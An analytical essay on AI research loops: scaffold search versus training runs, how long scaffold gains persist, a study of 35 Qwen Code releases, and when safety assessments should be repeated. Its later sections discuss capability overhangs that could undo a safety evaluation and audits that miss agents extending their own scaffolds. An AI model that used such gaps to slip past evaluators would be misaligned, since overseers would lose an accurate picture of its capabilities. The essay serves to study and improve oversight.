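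A *shallow loop*, such as scaffold search, changes prompts and scaffolds but not the model's weights. A *deep loop* ends in a new model. An AI company runs one when its agents help train a model by writing training code, preparing data or running experiments, and that model then does the same work for its successor.

Shallow loops are so much faster than deep ones that hundreds of shallow cycles could fit into one deep cycle. A typical Meta-Harness run tests about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. In *gw's Shortform*, forum writer gw (2026) reports outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, not counting the research beforehand.

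Speed alone is a poor guide to the total gain, which also depends on size and persistence. *Speed* is how many improvements a loop makes in a given time, *size* is how much each one adds, and *persistence* is the share of the gain that remains after the model changes. Meta-Harness searched quickly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the scaffold it found solved only one or two more tasks than the best one it started from. A training run is slow, but it improves the weights, so the gain stays with the model in any scaffold a developer uses.

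OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a reason to expect more from deep loops. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a shallow loop makes better use of the intelligence a model already has, and only a deep loop adds to it.

The two kinds of loop can also feed each other. Harness-Zero, for example, began with agents improving a scaffold and ended with new weights.

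### A simple model of accumulation

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Let *A* be the stock of scaffold gains, meaning the number of points that current scaffolds add to a model's score. Scaffold work adds *S* points in each model generation, and a share *ρ* (rho) of the stock survives each release. Then

*A*(next) = *ρA* + *S*

If *ρ* is below 1, a larger stock loses more points at each release. The stock stops growing when the loss equals the new work, which happens at

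*A* = *S* / (1 − *ρ*)

Suppose better scaffolds also help researchers build the next model. The underlying model improves by 10 points per generation without scaffolds, and each point of stock adds 0.3 points to that, so a stock of *A* points gives progress of 10 + 0.3*A* per generation.

| Share surviving a release (*ρ*) | Stock with *S* = 4 | Progress per generation with *S* = 4 | Progress per generation with *S* = 8 |
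|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 22 | 34 |

When nothing survives a release (*ρ* = 0), doubling the pace of scaffold work raises progress from 11.2 to 12.4. Keeping the original pace and raising *ρ* to 0.9 brings progress to 22. Reaching 22 with *ρ* at zero would take ten times as much scaffold work in every generation. However, starting from nothing with *ρ* at 0.9, the stock takes seven generations to pass the halfway mark of 20 points.

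If scaffolds didn't help build models, the model alone would improve by 10 points per generation in every row of the table. The complete system would eventually stay 4, 5.3 or 40 points ahead of it, and both would improve at the same rate. Gains that expire therefore raise the level of performance, but they affect its growth only by helping to build the next model.

That route could still produce acceleration. Ursekar and colleagues found that later models tend to be better at improving scaffolds. One way to model this is to set *S* at 4% of the model's own score on an open-ended scale. With *ρ* at zero, a model at 100 gets 4 points from its scaffold and its successor improves by 11.2. A model at 200 gets 8 points and its successor improves by 12.4. Progress speeds up even though every scaffold expires, because the weights carry the benefit forward.

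*ρ* is uncertain, and the result is very sensitive to it near 1. Raising *ρ* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the stock. At 1, the stock never levels off, and progress per generation rises by another 1.2 points each time. The comparisons of successive models gave retention figures above and below 1, mostly with wide margins of error, so they don't show whether the stock levels off or keeps growing. Each figure also measures one scaffold across one release, whereas *ρ* describes all the scaffolding in use.

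Two of the model's assumptions probably overstate the value of scaffold work. The model treats *S* as constant, but searches that began from a good scaffold removed only about 2% of the remaining failures, so new work should add less as the stock grows. The model also assumes that a point gained on a benchmark helps people build models, and nobody has measured the 0.3.

### What an expired scaffold leaves behind

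A scaffold that no longer helps may already have produced something still useful. The main candidates are training data, faster code, experimental results and behavior trained into a model's weights.

Good training data can improve many later models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The test used little computation and fairly easy benchmarks. The better data came from improved collection and filtering of text rather than from agents, so the study doesn't show how much good data scaffolds produce.

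Harness-Zero provides part of that link, because its scaffolds shaped the transcripts that trained the small model. But transcripts can become outdated too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly all of the simulated app tasks with a minimal scaffold, so it would gain little from transcripts that teach a weaker model those tasks.

When an agent makes code faster, the gain outlasts the agent, because the code saves time on every later run, whichever model someone uses to launch it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 on speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This pilot compared models rather than scaffolds, but a faster script is a lasting gain of this kind.

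A harder test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. METR (2026) reports that by April 2026, four recent entries were credited to AI agents. Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun, was later used to train large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. An optimizer is the part of a training program that determines how to adjust the model's weights. Muon's adoption is evidence that such code lasts, but because human researchers developed it, it isn't evidence that agents write such code.

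In July, METR (2026) estimated what agents working alone could add to the speedrun. It started six runs from a record of 85.56 seconds and spent more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, of which about 70% were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

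METR also calculated the budget above which people are a better investment than agents. Human labor cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, which put that budget between zero and $3,000. Running experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its own scaffold was wasteful and expects a better one to make the same lasting product for significantly less money, but probably not to raise the maximum speedup.

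Experimental results stay useful after the agent that produced them is obsolete, because they can guide the next project. OpenAI has published the most detailed record of this, reporting in September that experiments per researcher were at their highest since it began tracking them in January 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Researchers' use of Codex also grew over that time. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that they had substantially more computing power too, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

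OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed in November with measures of agent use, code and experiments. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

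Grendel1209 (2026), a reader of the report's charts, noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that these measures had diverged. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen around eightfold on a naive reading, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Experiments need computing power as well as code, which may be why they didn't keep pace. A count of experiments also doesn't show whether they became more informative. Still, experimental results are closer to a lasting product than lines of code are, and the number of experiments grew much less.

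Behavior trained into a model's weights doesn't depend on a scaffold's code, but it can still depend on having a scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares a model trained to work in SWE-agent with the same model without that training, on writing a missing piece of a program. The trained model did better inside the scaffold with ten steps allowed. Both models did even better without the scaffold, where the training gave no advantage. The trained model needed 75 steps in the scaffold to match either model's performance without it.

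New weights also replace old ones. When a developer trains its next model from scratch, behavior the last model learned carries over only if the developer trains it in again. The transcripts and the training method may therefore outlast the weights.

### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

All of this assumes that scaffold work produces gains. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The researchers ran 35 successive releases with the same underlying model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each release attempted every task twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

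The agent Qwen Code put out about ten releases a week, counting test builds, and its developers merged about 20 changes a day. But the share of tasks it solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend. One of the earliest releases scored the 39%. Average token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

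Expiry cannot explain this result because the model never changed, so *ρ* was effectively 1 in the notation above. The stock should have grown by *S* with each scaffold release. The flat score suggests that the average *S* was close to zero on these tasks, or that new faults cancelled out the improvements. There is some sign of cancelling, since releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more tasks.

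Token use rose because the opening prompt, which includes instructions and tool descriptions, grew by about 8% and the agent took 18% more turns. The two increases compounded because each extra turn repeats the longer prompt. One release came out a day after its predecessor and solved the same 26% of tasks with 52% more tokens. It rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented tool output. Both changes had passed all the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved.

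The flat trend is less certain than the rise in cost. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that two runs of the same task agreed 87.7% of the time, which implies a random error of about 2.5 points in each release's score. With that much error, the scores of 35 equally good releases would span about 10 points by chance. The observed scores spanned 16, so some releases probably did differ. But the noise could hide a modest improvement. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.21, which is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a moderate rise.

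The setup may also have missed some improvements. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which works against a scaffold that takes more turns. The researchers used a model they could run on their own server, and a stronger one might have made better use of the new features. Some of the work, such as translating the interface into other languages, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. The scoring counts only whether a patch passes the tests. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified patches that pass, so later releases could have written better patches without solving more tasks.

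The study shows that a team can release software very quickly for months without a detectable gain on a standard measure, even when no new model makes its work obsolete. It covers only one agent and one model, so it can't show that scaffold work is generally useless.

### Faster models and shorter leads

Lead time shrinks whenever models improve faster, and there are signs that they are doing so.

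Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text outside its training data, before any later stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If benchmark progress sped up by the same factor, the lead from a 10-point scaffold gain would last about two weeks instead of a little under four months.

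However, benchmark scores need not follow pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability measure.

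METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which may explain why loss broke from its trend while two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

The acceleration may also be temporary. According to gw, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research at once. If so, lead times would shorten while the company caught up and then lengthen again. gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

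A capability index is the better guide to lead time because it measures what finished models can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress also sped up about twofold in late 2025.

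The earlier lead-time estimate is based mostly on Anthropic models released before that second speed-up. If coding scores followed the index, a lead of just under four months would now be closer to two, leaving developers less time to recover the cost of a scaffold.

Faster releases also lower the stock. A team that adds one point a month adds four points between releases if models arrive every four months, but only two if they arrive every two months. With the same *ρ*, the stock then settles at half the level. This doesn't apply if the team's own work speeds up as much as the releases do, which automated search might make possible.

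### The dispute over a reserve of unused gains

If better scaffolds are possible than any built so far, today's models can do more than anyone has seen them do. Some people who study AI risk worry about this unused capability, often called an *overhang*, because a better scaffold can make it available to every user of an existing model within days, with no training run beforehand as a warning. Others think the overhang is small and that waiting for better training yields more than any amount of scaffold work.

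People who expect a large reserve of undiscovered gains point out that most models are replaced before anyone has searched much for better scaffolds and prompts. Companies that build coding agents may also know things that evaluators don't. If so, an evaluator's failure to find a gain is weak evidence that none exists. Many tests also resemble SWE-bench, where even a small loop does well, and might miss gains on longer or messier work.

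Some insiders have thought a few months of scaffold work could matter a great deal. METR's July note cites a survey in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after a hypothetical three months of scaffolding work. In Rodionov's puzzle experiment, which measured the effect of an actual scaffold, GPT-5.5 in the specialized scaffold matched GPT-5.6 Sol in the general one. On that benchmark, the specialized scaffold was therefore worth roughly one model release to GPT-5.5.

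The opposing side can cite METR's February 2026 comparison, in which neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly beat METR's own scaffolds. METR had put considerable work into those scaffolds, so they were a serious baseline. Its NanoGPT runs point the same way, since METR expects better software to reduce their cost rather than raise maximum performance. The 35 releases of Qwen Code, all tested with the same model, also didn't reveal clear untapped capability in it.

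The strongest version of this view is a forecast that the best scaffold of the next few years would add less to a current model than six months of better training would. At the 2025 pace of about 2.7 points a month on SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold would have had to add more than about 16 points to beat six months of waiting. The puzzle scaffold's gain of about 21 points is larger than that, but the two benchmarks are not comparable. METR's near-zero gain would fall far short. Whether a scaffold beats waiting probably differs by task, and depends heavily on how good the existing scaffold is.

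Further training, like scaffolding, can release ability that a model already has. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that pretraining had already supplied abilities that reinforcement learning later made usable. Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration it measured roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the labs' growing focus on reinforcement learning. If that acceleration came from releasing unused ability, the gain was much larger than any scaffold has produced on a comparable measure. But it required new training, so evaluators would at least have had a new model to test.

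The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company deciding where to spend its effort should compare scaffold work with waiting for the next model, and waiting may well be the better choice. An evaluator who has declared a model safe has to consider how much better scaffolds could improve that model before its successor arrives. Even a gain equal to only a few months' progress could invalidate the evaluation if someone achieved it the following week.

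### When to repeat a safety assessment

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), researchers at the company OnCorps, argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that leading AI companies, under their safety frameworks, already test models with good scaffolds but mostly decide when to test again by looking at training. A new assessment follows a finished training run or a jump in computation. Rewriting the scaffold between assessments does not trigger a new one. They want auditors to track whether an agent is extending its own scaffold, as well as whether its weights have changed.

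Their argument has a mathematical part, which is short. Suppose an agent keeps revising its work and a quality score *V* can't exceed 1. If the score starts at *V*₀ and round *t* adds *η*ₜ, then

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀

If the quality score cannot exceed 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4 in total. At most eight rounds can therefore add 0.05 or more, and the gains must shrink toward zero. The agent could keep improving by a fixed amount forever only if its quality score had no ceiling and the set of changes it could reach kept growing.

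Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then apply this to a model with frozen weights. They assume that rewriting the scaffold can bring new changes within reach. For instance, an agent might write a script for isolating tests and later use it to check patches that it previously couldn't. They also assume that the weights set a ceiling that no scaffold can exceed. Freezing the model therefore guarantees a limit, but not steady behavior before reaching it, because a new scaffold could produce a sudden improvement below the ceiling.

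They also prove that choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the ceiling of the best agent, although it may reach that ceiling sooner. A computer proof checker confirmed the algebra and refuted one of the researchers' conjectures, but it could not check the two assumptions. The conclusion about audits depends on the assumption that scaffolds extend a model's reach, which needs to be tested experimentally.

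The paper's data don't establish whether gains approach a ceiling. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Claude Sonnet model had four rounds to fix each of 55 software problems. After the first attempt, Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029, while Haiku's fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033. The gains shrank as predicted, but the average included tasks that were already solved and could not improve, and the remaining tasks were harder. Either effect could explain some of the decline even if there were no ceiling.

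The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. But 9,395 human programming sessions from before AI tools had the same pattern. People tend to make large changes early and then polish, so the decline need not come from a limit on what the AI can do. Neither dataset includes a comparison of different scaffolds on the same model.

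Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would, though they haven't run it. It keeps one model and gives it four scaffolds in turn:

- no tools
- the ability to run tests
- tests plus code search
- all of these, plus the ability to write new tools and keep them for later rounds

Every scaffold would run on the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a success. The researchers would record the gain per round and the share of tasks the model solves at least once in many attempts. Given enough attempts, that share should stay flat if a scaffold only helps the model reach the same answers sooner, but level off higher if it lets the model solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. A flat share across all four scaffolds would count against the hypothesis.

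Other experiments make the assumption plausible. In Evo-Bench, a fixed model did far better on search tasks after Claude Opus 4.8 rebuilt its scaffold, which had started without a web search tool. Many of those tasks presumably need facts that the model could not have produced from its weights, however many times it tried. This case is easy because any evaluator would think of adding web search. It is less clear how often a scaffold rewritten by an agent lets a model do something that it did not do with a competent evaluator's scaffold.

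The fact that scaffold gains expire offers little reassurance, because a gain that disappears with the next model still applies in full to the current one for as long as people use that model. A company that assesses each model only at release could therefore miss an improvement that appears a month later and no longer matters by the next release.

Testing after every scaffold update isn't practical either, because an agent like Qwen Code has about ten releases a week and most of them change little. A more workable rule would be to retest when a scaffold gains a new kind of ability, such as internet access, tools it can write and keep, or a much larger budget for repeated attempts. Some of these retests would be unnecessary, because new abilities don't always improve performance much. A small fixed set of tasks, run automatically on each release, could catch changes that nobody expected to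 matter.
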